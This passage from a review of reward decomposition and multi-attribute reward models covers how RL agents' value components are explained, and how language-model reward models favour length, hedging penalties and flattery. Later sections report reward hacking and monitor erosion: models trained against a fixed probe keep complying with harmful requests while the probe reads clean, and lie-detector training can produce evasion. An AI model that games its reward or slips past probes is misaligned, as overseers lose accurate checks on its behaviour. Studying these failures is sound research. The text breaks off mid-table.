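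In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent lands a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad determined almost all of the agent's choices, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The agent still landed safely, so no one would have noticed this from its score.

### What people learned from the components

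*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested such explanations on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and tried 14 times to predict its next target. After each prediction, some saw bars showing the value of each reward component, some saw maps of the parts of the game that most affected those values, some saw both, and some saw neither.

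People who saw the bars described the agent's method significantly better at the end. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. But the explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. At one point, everyone who had seen only the bars predicted wrongly. At three others, the people with both kinds of explanation did worst and those with neither did best, apparently because there was too much to take in.

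A component comparison covers one situation at a time, so somebody has to choose which situations to examine. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a program that picks situations where the choice of action matters most. They asked 127 people to judge what several driving agents prioritized, and 159 people to do the same for agents playing Pac-Man. The component bars improved people's answers in both studies, but the selected situations alone helped only in Pac-Man. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people who saw both the bars and the selected situations ranked these correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 18% for people who saw neither. Better answers did not come with greater confidence.

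The test suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because it asked about priorities that the bars show almost directly. For Pac-Man, the researchers also used the agents' values to help decide the right answers. The study is therefore good evidence that people can read the bars, but weaker evidence that the bars describe an agent's behaviour correctly.

### When a component is wrong

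The agents in that study learned with a method called HRA, which Juozapaitis and colleagues had already shown to be unreliable for explanations. HRA trains each component as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that component alone. Their own method uses the action a⁺ that is best overall:

HRA: Q꜀(s, a) → r꜀ + γ max Q꜀(s′, a′)

Their method: Q꜀(s, a) → r꜀ + γ Q꜀(s′, a⁺)

In a small grid game, the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The treasure component predicted that the agent would take the treasure on the next move, while the gold component predicted a trip to collect gold. The sum counted both, even though taking the treasure would have ended the game. Bumping into the wall therefore had a higher estimated value than taking the treasure, and this remained true after every bump. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that with their rule and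 a table of values, every component converges to the correct value for the best policy.

The penalties that Anderson's participants noticed had a different cause. During training, that agent sometimes attacked its own side at random while exploring, and its value components reflected this behaviour. It no longer explored after training, but the values still included those attacks.

Named components make some errors easy to catch. The value of a component that contains only penalties can't be positive, yet Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive estimates and traced them to the program that adjusts the network's weights. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) compared each component's predictions with the reward the agent went on to collect. In Lunar Lander, the landing component's predictions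 stopped matching the reward shortly after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it awards the landing points, and nothing the agent could observe changed during the wait. Adding the time the agent had been motionless to its observations improved the predictions.

The extra predictions can reduce performance. In eight test environments, a simple version of MacGlashan and colleagues' method earned much less reward than the same type of agent with a single value estimate. After two changes to the training procedure, the version with components did slightly better than the single-estimate agent.

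### Outcomes that do not affect the choice

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) point out in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* that an agent may never take a predicted outcome into account. This can happen even when the prediction is accurate. For example, the agent does not use a belief map to choose its actions, and a developer could delete some extra heads without changing any action. Reward components are less likely to have this problem if the agent chooses by their sum.

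Lin and colleagues extend this advantage to outcomes that are not rewards. Their agent first predicts features that people have chosen, such as fuel use or a safe landing, and calculates each action's value from those predictions alone:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Q_F is the list of predicted features and C is a learned function that combines them. Training on reward adjusts only C, while training on the features adjusts only the predictions, so the agent can't improve its reward by changing what "fuel use" stands for. If C is a weighted sum with weights w, the difference between two actions is

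Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = w · [Q_F(s, a) − Q_F(s, b)]

For more complicated functions, the method assigns each feature a share of the difference so that the shares add up exactly. The form of the model does not guarantee a useful explanation, because a single feature equal to the reward would satisfy every equation without explaining anything.

A component can be part of the sum and still not affect the decision. In the robot's table, avoiding collisions has the highest value, but that value is the same for both actions. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence by removing it and calculating how much this changes the direction in which training would adjust the agent's action. In Lunar Lander, shaping rewards kept a large influence throughout training, which supports the earlier finding. But the measure considers only small adjustments. If just two components depend on the action,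 their slopes cancel at the best action, so the measure assigns them the same influence however different their values are.

The measure also helped fix an agent that was learning to walk. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent tended to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues started with a very low penalty and raised it gradually, and the agent learned to walk faster. This improvement is better evidence that they had found the cause than the influence scores alone.

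*ANTE* (2026) applies outcome prediction to agents that write software. Before each tool call, the agent writes down whether it expects the command to run and a test to pass. Training on the actual results adjusts only these forecasts, while training on reward adjusts the agent's reasoning and actions. The forecast comes just before the action in the same message, so it could influence the action. Accuracy alone can't show this influence, but a researcher could test for it by changing the forecast and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

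### Reasons that nobody has named

The designer chooses the components, so a comparison can't reveal a reason outside them. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to split an existing reward program into named parts, which saves work but adds nothing to what the reward already contained. In *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026), the agent learns its own components, but they are unnamed, so a person would have to work out what each one means.

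*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits the value of a player's action into parts for shots, loss of possession and time with the ball near the opponents' goal. The researchers set the weights by hand, and a user can change them to see how the ranking of actions changes. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the weights does not show how an agent would behave if it were retrained. Without the closeness bonus, the delivery robot's options would be worth 25 and 29, so it would hand over the parcel. But both figures are still based on the robot behaving as before at every later address.

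Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, found a case where death was the missing category. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. It earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost 0.1 points whenever its health rose or fell. It died by walking into lava in 69% of its games.

The researchers changed only one thing in a situation and recorded how the value estimate changed, without splitting the value into components. Giving the agent the tools and materials typical of a late stage lowered the estimate in both early and late situations for 89% of the pairs they tested. This suggests that possessions lower the estimate because they indicate how many achievements the agent has already completed.

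Once few achievements remain, the reward from staying alive comes mostly from changes in health. If the agent loses a point of health now and regains it ten steps later, the total reward is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01, because later rewards count for less. Entering lava ends the game with no penalty. Just before the agent entered lava, its food, water or energy was almost always low, and the value estimate was negative in 72% of cases.

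Separate values for achievements and health would probably have revealed the reason, since continuing would have scored below zero on health and walking into lava would have scored zero. Survival could not have had its own value, because the reward had no survival component. When Naderi and colleagues added a 2-point penalty for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and succeeded more often at the two hardest achievements. This result supports their explanation more directly than the value estimates do, because in this kind of agent a policy separate from those estimates chooses the actions.

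## Reward models that score several attributes

Designers of games and robots usually write the reward themselves, so they can name its parts from the start. A reward model for a language model instead learns one score from people's choices between pairs of responses, without the reasons for those choices. Some developers therefore ask people to rate properties such as correctness and verbosity separately, and train the reward model to predict each rating. Others try to remove the effect of one suspected shortcut, usually length, from the score.

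### How choices become a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and add a head that computes one number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into the probability that people choose response A over response B:

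P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both does not change it.

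Suppose a reward model adds a to a response's score if it is correct and b if it is long. If the chosen response is both correct and long and the other is neither, their scores differ by a + b. A model with a = 1 and b = 0 therefore has the same loss on this pair as one with a = 0 and b = 1, although the first rewards only correctness and the second only length. The two models prefer opposite responses only when the correct response is the shorter one. The first model then gives the correct response a 73% chance of being chosen, and the second gives it 27%. Such pairs may be rare in the training data. If annotators themselves favour length, the model with the lowest loss will favour it too.

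### Five ratings instead of one choice

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and the final dataset has two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. The reward model has five outputs computed from the same features, and training reduces the squared error of each.

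Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict verbosity can tell it apart from quality. That isn't guaranteed, since Müller and Berens's X-ray networks had an output for the patient's sex and still used sex as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of the data mattered more than the number of outputs. Llama 3 70B trained on HelpSteer2 got 88.8% right on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The same model got 66.1% when trained on the older HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes but only one annotator per response. Five outputs alone were clearly not enough, since the model did better, at 73.9%, when trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of plain choices between pairs. HelpSteer2 also contains responses from stronger models than HelpSteer does, so better ratings may not explain the whole gap between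 the two.

To train a language model, developers usually have to combine the outputs into one number. They can use a fixed weighted sum, or they can let the weights depend on the prompt, as in ArmoRM, another reward model from 2024:

R(x, y) = Σₖ gₖ(x) rₖ(x, y)

Here rₖ is the predicted score for attribute k. A small network computes the weight gₖ from the prompt alone, so both responses in a pair get the same weights. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.8% on RewardBench, while their own largest model, with 340 billion, scored 92.0%.

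Two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn show what separate scores can add. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) includes both. The false answer is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone", while the correct one is short. The reward model FsfairX scored them −3.031 and −3.047 respectively, which gives the false answer a 50.4% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry model. The attribute scores and weights below are invented, and they make the two answers tie exactly.

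| Attribute | Weight | Long answer with a false claim | Short, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Coherence | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The long answer loses one point of its total on correctness and regains it on verbosity and complexity. A developer who saw only the totals, both 2.8, might think the two answers were equally good. A model that sets its weights by prompt could classify this as a factual question and use weights of 0.8 for correctness, 0.1 each for coherence and complexity, and 0 for verbosity. The totals would then be 2.2 for the long answer and 3.7 for the correct one, giving the correct answer an 82% chance of being preferred. But if developers fit the weights to choices by people who like long answers, the weights can reintroduce the preference for length, though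 developers could then see it in the weight for verbosity.

### Ratings that share one impression

The separate scores are useful only if the correctness score is accurate for the invented hormone. People who like a response may rate it highly on every attribute, and five ratings then provide little more information than one. In HelpSteer2, the other ratings vary widely in how much information they add to the helpfulness rating. The last column below shows one minus the squared correlation with helpfulness.

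| Attribute | Agreement between raters | Correlation with helpfulness | Variation not shared with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.943 | 11% |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.498 | 75% |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.181 | 97% |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.060 | 99.6% |

For correctness, the unexplained 11% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on the five-step scale. In the older dataset, the correlation was 0.853, which left 27% unexplained. Wang and colleagues attribute the newer dataset's higher correlation to its better responses. Because almost all of these are coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, they argue that accuracy determines how helpful a response is.

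That is plausible, but raters probably also let one impression of a response influence both scores. Two people who rate the same response for correctness have an agreement of only 0.79, and the average of three such ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. If each person's errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the averages should not correlate above roughly 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The observed correlation is a little higher, as it would be if people carried a mistaken impression from one rating to the next. The calculation is rough because the measure of agreement is not exactly a correlation and the researchers removed responses on which raters disagreed strongly about helpfulness.

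An output trained on these ratings will get few examples of responses marked helpful but wrong, which are the cases where it is most needed. An annotator who believed in the autumn hormone would probably have given the long answer high marks for both helpfulness and correctness. Verbosity ratings, by contrast, barely predict helpfulness in this dataset, so the verbosity output has much to learn that the helpfulness ratings don't capture, and the helpfulness output gains little by using length.

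### A separate output for length

Most preference data are less tidy, but a computer can count length exactly, without raters. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used this to split the reward into a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, two outputs of the same final layer. Their sum has to explain people's choices:

L_rank = −log σ(r_Q(A) + r_L(A) − r_Q(B) − r_L(B))

where A is the response that people chose. A second loss pushes the outputs apart:

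L_length = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the correlation across all responses in a training batch, and length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The lowest possible value is −1, when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. Another penalty pushes the weights of the two outputs towards being orthogonal. After training, the developer discards r_L and uses only r_Q as the reward.

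An invented batch of four responses shows what the second loss does:

| Length in tokens | Length score | Quality score, early in training | Quality score, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 300 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Early on, the quality score has a correlation of 0.8 with length, so the loss is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Later the correlation is 0 and the loss is −1. The sum of the two scores is still highest for the longest response, which people also ranked first, but the quality score is now highest for the 200-token response.

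Chen and colleagues report that their method almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Language models trained with it also did better than models trained with a simpler remedy, which subtracts a fixed amount per token from an ordinary reward.

The new ranking in the table is better if the longest response was padded, because the method has then removed a shortcut. But if that response was long because it alone answered the whole question, the method has removed part of its quality from the score. The loss is −1 in both cases. Makar and colleagues reweighted their data to avoid this problem, but ODIN applies its penalty to the batch without reweighting it.

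### Varying length while correctness stays the same

A correlation between reward and length cannot show whether a reward model rewards length itself or something that long responses tend to contain. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *One Bias After Another* using school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. For each problem, they took a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one of similar length (171 words), and had a language model lengthen the correct one to an average of 477 words. They measured how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

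| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of equal length, and its 83.7% came from scoring longer solutions higher. The four newer models were trained on data curated to remove the preference for long responses, and they now often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but it should not outweigh the penalty for a wrong answer.

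The newer models would have looked biased towards longer responses in an ordinary test. On RewardBench 2, a varied set of prompts and responses, their scores rose with length (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). A developer who saw only those correlations might have added a length penalty and made the fault in mathematics worse.

Pooling different prompts can also hide a preference for length among responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier correction that estimates how scores depend on length across all prompts. It cut the average strength of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but among responses to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.12, up from 0.10 before the correction. ODIN's length loss also pools different prompts, so a value near −1 would not rule out such a preference.

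### Biases that yield to a correction and biases that persist

The correction in the last column of the table uses a simple probe. Fein and colleagues average the reward model's final features over long correct solutions, subtract the average over short correct ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they remove from the features h of every response:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

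Because both sets of solutions are correct, the direction should contain little information about correctness. Removing the direction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models and hardly changed their results on short solutions. It did not improve DeBERTa's scoring, because little other useful information remained in that model. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

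The same method also reduced the penalty for hedging. Before the correction, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. After it, the penalty was under 2 points for every model. The corrected models did not prefer hedged answers indiscriminately. On a general knowledge test, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer in 65% of cases where it had ranked the answers correctly by itself, and in 34% of cases where it had not.

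The correction only partly removed a third bias, towards options in a certain position in the list. On multiple-choice mathematics, it cut the variation in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but left Skywork-Llama-8B's at about 7.7.

Reward models still tended to agree with users who were wrong. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement often made the models less willing to accept correct suggestions. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, it raised acceptance of wrong suggestions from 76% to 89% and, on questions the model had got wrong by itself, lowered acceptance of correct suggestions from 96% to 28%. Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, so the features for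 agreement and for correctness overlap.

The reward models also gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations between style and score averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.37 in one case. Fein and colleagues found that a classifier could detect style from the features, but no single direction accounted for it. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, by contrast, removing one direction cut a classifier's AUC from 0.996 to 0.509.

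### When length may carry information

Experiments can hold correctness fixed in mathematics, but for most prompts nobody can say how long a good answer should be. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, examined 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators of ordinary responses. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the response it was compared with. One response was long in 59% of judgements, and it won 73% of those, which is equivalent to a one-point reward advantage in the Bradley-Terry model. The advantage changed little with the cut-off, from 0.91 points at 1.25 times as many words to 1.05 at three times as many.

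Their method gives each annotator k a bias θₖ towards long responses:

P(k chooses A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + θₖ (δ_A − δ_B))

where δ is 1 for a long response and 0 otherwise. The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The reward r of a response is then proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it.

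The bias term changes how strongly each judgement updates the model. If the model currently gives both responses the same reward, ordinary DPO gives the update a weight of 0.5 whichever response wins. With a bias of 0.8 towards the long response, a win for that response gets a weight of 0.31, because the bias already explains part of the win, and a win for the short one gets 0.69.

Annotators' votes do not determine how large their bias toward long responses is. A 73% win rate for long responses fits equally well if they are 1 point better and annotators have no bias, if the responses are equally good and the bias is 1 point, or if long responses are 0.2 points better and the bias is 0.8. Ferrara and colleagues prove that adding any amount to the reward of every long response, and subtracting it from every annotator's bias, leaves the probability of every judgement unchanged. If annotators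 overlap enough in what they judge, the votes do determine how much more one annotator favours length than another, but not how much of the preference they all share is a mistake.

In practice, most of the shared preference ends up in the biases, because the reward and the biases both start at zero and the biases learn faster. On the length data, the shared bias settled at about 0.8 in a small model and 0.7 in a larger one. The method therefore assumes that the original language model's answers were about the right length. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased could replace this assumption.

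Another test of the method used 60 simulated annotators who preferred responses signed with certain names, so the true biases were known. The estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98 for the two kinds of name. With the real annotators, ordinary DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the method removed about half of this increase. The reward's predictions of new votes are better evidence that the method worked. Ordinary DPO predicted votes 13 percentage points better when one response was markedly longer than when neither was, as a model that relies on length would. With the bias term, the difference fell to 2 points or less.

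### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model for each new bias is expensive, so two other groups edit the trained model. Shinoda and colleagues use 500 examples to find the neurons (individual numbers that a network computes at each layer) whose values correlate most strongly with length, the number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. They then fix each of these neurons at its median value for every response, so it can no longer affect which response scores higher.

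The researchers edited 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX. The table gives FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character.

| FsfairX | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Neurons fixed | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |

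Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their edit avoids the usual trade-off, in which a model improves on one kind of pair and gets worse on the other. In FsfairX, it did so by changing very little. When choosing between responses for a new dataset, the edited FsfairX favoured the longer one in 63% of cases, the same as before, while GRM's share fell from 55% to 52%. The edit did reverse FsfairX's ranking of the two answers about autumn leaves, with the false answer now scoring −3.125 and the correct one −3.063, and language models trained on the edited scores did somewhat better on most tests. The score may not depend on a neuron that correlates with length, and other neurons may hold the same information, like the second copy of a variable in Jiang's example.

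*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the final layer, which computes the reward as r = w · h from the features h and weights w. The paper assembles 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one. The flaws are of 13 kinds, such as invented legal authorities, missing reasoning steps and necessary caveats that were removed. In the legal and policy pairs, the good and flawed responses have almost the same average length, so a length correction would not help.

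For each reward model they chose the three or four kinds of flaw that it handled worst. They collected pairs in which the model preferred the flawed response and averaged the difference in features, flawed minus good. This gives one direction for each kind of flaw. If P projects onto all of these directions, the new weights are

w_new = w − α P w

With a linear final layer and α = 1, this is the same operation as removing directions from the features, as Fein and colleagues do. The directions differ because they come from different examples. Both responses in each of Fein's pairs are correct, so the direction contains mainly verbosity. In HARVE's pairs, one response is better than the other, so the direction contains both the trick and the missing substance.

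In a small invented example, the two features are polish and accuracy, with weights of 2 and 1. A good response with features (1, 2) scores 4, and a flawed one with (3, 1) scores 7. The difference between them is (2, −1). Removing that direction from the weights lowers polish to 0.8 and raises accuracy to 1.6, but the two responses only tie at 4. With α = 1.25 the weights become 0.5 and 1.75, and the good response wins by 4 to 3.25. Liu and colleagues chose α on separate data, and it was above 1 for all eight reward models. The method therefore does more than delete a shortcut, because it uses a few labelled pairs to give the final layer the opposite preference.

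On new pairs with the chosen kinds of flaw, the eight models scored the good response higher in 86% of pairs on average, up from 62%. These averages are calculated from the individual results; the paper's summary gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on a mixture of general preference data and the same training pairs helped less for every model. For the other kinds of flaw, the average rose by about one point, and three models got worse. On a separate benchmark of difficult pairs, editing raised GRM-Llama-3.2's score from 32% to 64% on conversation but lowered it from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

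## What happens when the extra scores are optimised

A language model trained on a reward model's scores learns to give answers that score higher. The same happens with any extra score that developers optimise, whether they add it to the reward or the loss, or use it to decide which answers to keep. A score that detected flattery well when developers only recorded it may miss most flattery once they optimise it, because training favours the kinds that the score does not detect.

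### How selection wears out a score

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers, half of them flattering. A probe flags 90% of the flattering answers and 10% of the honest ones by mistake. The developer keeps only the unflagged answers and trains the model to write more like them.

| | Honest answers | Flattering answers | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 500 | 500 | 0.90 |
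| The 500 answers that the probe passes | 450 | 50 | 0.50 |

Flattery falls from 50% of answers to 10%. But if the retrained model produces the same mix of answers it was trained on, the probe passes them all, so it no longer helps find the flattering ones. If the developer also rewards answers that users like, and each round of training doubles the odds that an answer is flattering, those odds rise from 1 to 9 at the start to 32 to 9 after five rounds. The probe still passes every answer, although 78% of them are now flattering.

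A second, equally accurate probe kept out of training would flag 90% of these flattering answers if its errors were unrelated to the first probe's, but none if it missed the same answers.

### Putting a probe into the reward

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, added such a probe to a reward. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. They fitted a probe for it to the features of a reward model called UltraRM and subtracted the probe's score S from the reward R:

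R_new = R − λS

The researchers set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward. A language model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and they kept the comment with the highest reward. Some prompts said the user liked the poem and others said the user disliked it, and GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the ordinary reward, but less with the penalty.

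GPT-4 measured the flattery, which provided a separate check on the probe. But choosing the best of 32 comments optimises the probe's score only mildly, because the choice is limited to what the model already writes, whereas training can make a rare kind of answer common. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applied much stronger pressure by training models directly to lower a probe's score for harmful or dishonest answers. When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Behaviour improved when the researchers instead refitted the probe after every training step, by running the same labelled answers through the changed model. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with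 one linear probe and to 0.75 with several used together. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to pick the best version of each model.

A probe penalizes bad answers without specifying good ones. The selected models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their responses were garbled. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a chicken dish it called a "bomb". The models trained for honesty, by contrast, stayed coherent and challenged false claims.

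How the probe is used in training may also matter. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried two methods on a small model that replied to toxic comments. In the first, the probe only ranked candidate replies, and the model learned to prefer the best to the worst. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUC afterwards was 0.977. In the second, they trained the model on toxic text and added the probe's score to the loss, so training could change the features that the probe read. Toxicity reached 35% with the penalty and 38% without it, and the probe's AUC was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it. Each result comes from one training run and 100 test prompts, so the penalty prevented only three toxic replies. Wehner and Fritz also cite work in which training against lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

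### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

A penalty can also reduce the behaviour it targets but make others worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting a reward for one bias can redirect optimisation to another, much as removing one shortcut made image networks fail more often on a second. Length, confidence and flattery tend to vary together in a model's answers, so changing the reward for one can change all three.

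Their main experiment used GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. The table gives averages over four runs for each value of λ.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
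| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at λ = 8, accuracy on open questions was 15 points lower than without the penalty. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this drop. The runs varied widely (95% confidence interval 29% to 52%), but the whole interval lies below the one for λ = 0. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the drop.

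There is weaker evidence that optimisation shifted to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which reward models already score lower, but they did not test whether the reward favoured confidence more strongly afterwards. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. The experiment covered only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

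Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. Suppose that a reward adds up length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. In their simplified model, each feature of the language model's answers has a normal distribution with variance 1. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the correction changes the results of training by

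change in average confidence = −corr(length, confidence) / β

change in average quality = −corr(length, quality) / β

These are correlations among the original language model's own answers, which a benchmark with ready-made answers does not contain. Four language models could therefore have the same benchmark result and different outcomes. With β = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
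|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, confidence goes down. The paper counts any change in another irrelevant feature as redirection, even a reduction that a developer might welcome, so the term covers more than replacing one bias with another. The proof still shows that the same correction can help one language model and harm another.

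The remedy is to measure the trained model's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this distinguishes the four outcomes if the developer measures true quality and every irrelevant feature that might change. They recommend testing with at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the necessary measurements. Measuring the answers detects harm but doesn't prevent it, and a clean result covers only the measured features.

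They also retested two length corrections by having reward models choose the best of 64 answers. The earlier correction, which almost eliminated the overall correlation between score and length, lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a single length direction, left accuracy at 71.3%. Across five reward models, their method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the entire gain came from the oldest model, DeBERTa.

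### Two accurate scores and a bad sum

Optimising length can go wrong because length is a poor stand-in for quality. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can also fail when every score is accurate. It defines a combined reward as exhibiting multi-reward hacking if, for any policy that maximises it, some other policy earns less combined reward but more true reward.

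Their simplified model has two policies and two scores, one for correctness and one for brevity. The terse policy always gives a short answer, which is right 10% of the time. The careful policy is right 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. Suppose the true reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a brief one, but the developer adds the two scores without weighting them.

| | Terse policy | Careful policy |
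|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Brevity | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Sum of the two scores | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| True reward | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The terse policy maximizes the sum even though the careful policy's true reward is more than four times as high, so the sum meets the definition. Each score is accurate, so auditing them separately would find no fault. The problem is that the sum rewards brevity as much as correctness, although brevity is much easier to achieve. Li and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of GRPO, training with any rule that treats the two scores alike and rewards success on either one ends with the terse policy, even if the model starts out much more likely to follow the careful one.

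Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would make the combined reward equal to the true reward in this example, but they may not work in training. GRPO divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. Imagine eight answers to a hard problem, all wrong and four of them short. If brevity has weight w, the short answers earn w and the others 0. The average and the standard deviation are both w/2, so a short answer gets

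(w − w/2) / (w/2) = 1

whether w is 0.5 or 0.01. On problems that the model can't yet solve, a small weight therefore rewards brevity as strongly as a large one.

Li and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems, giving a brevity point to answers under 200 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, where a problem counts as solved if one of four attempts is right:

| Reward used in training | Problems solved | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
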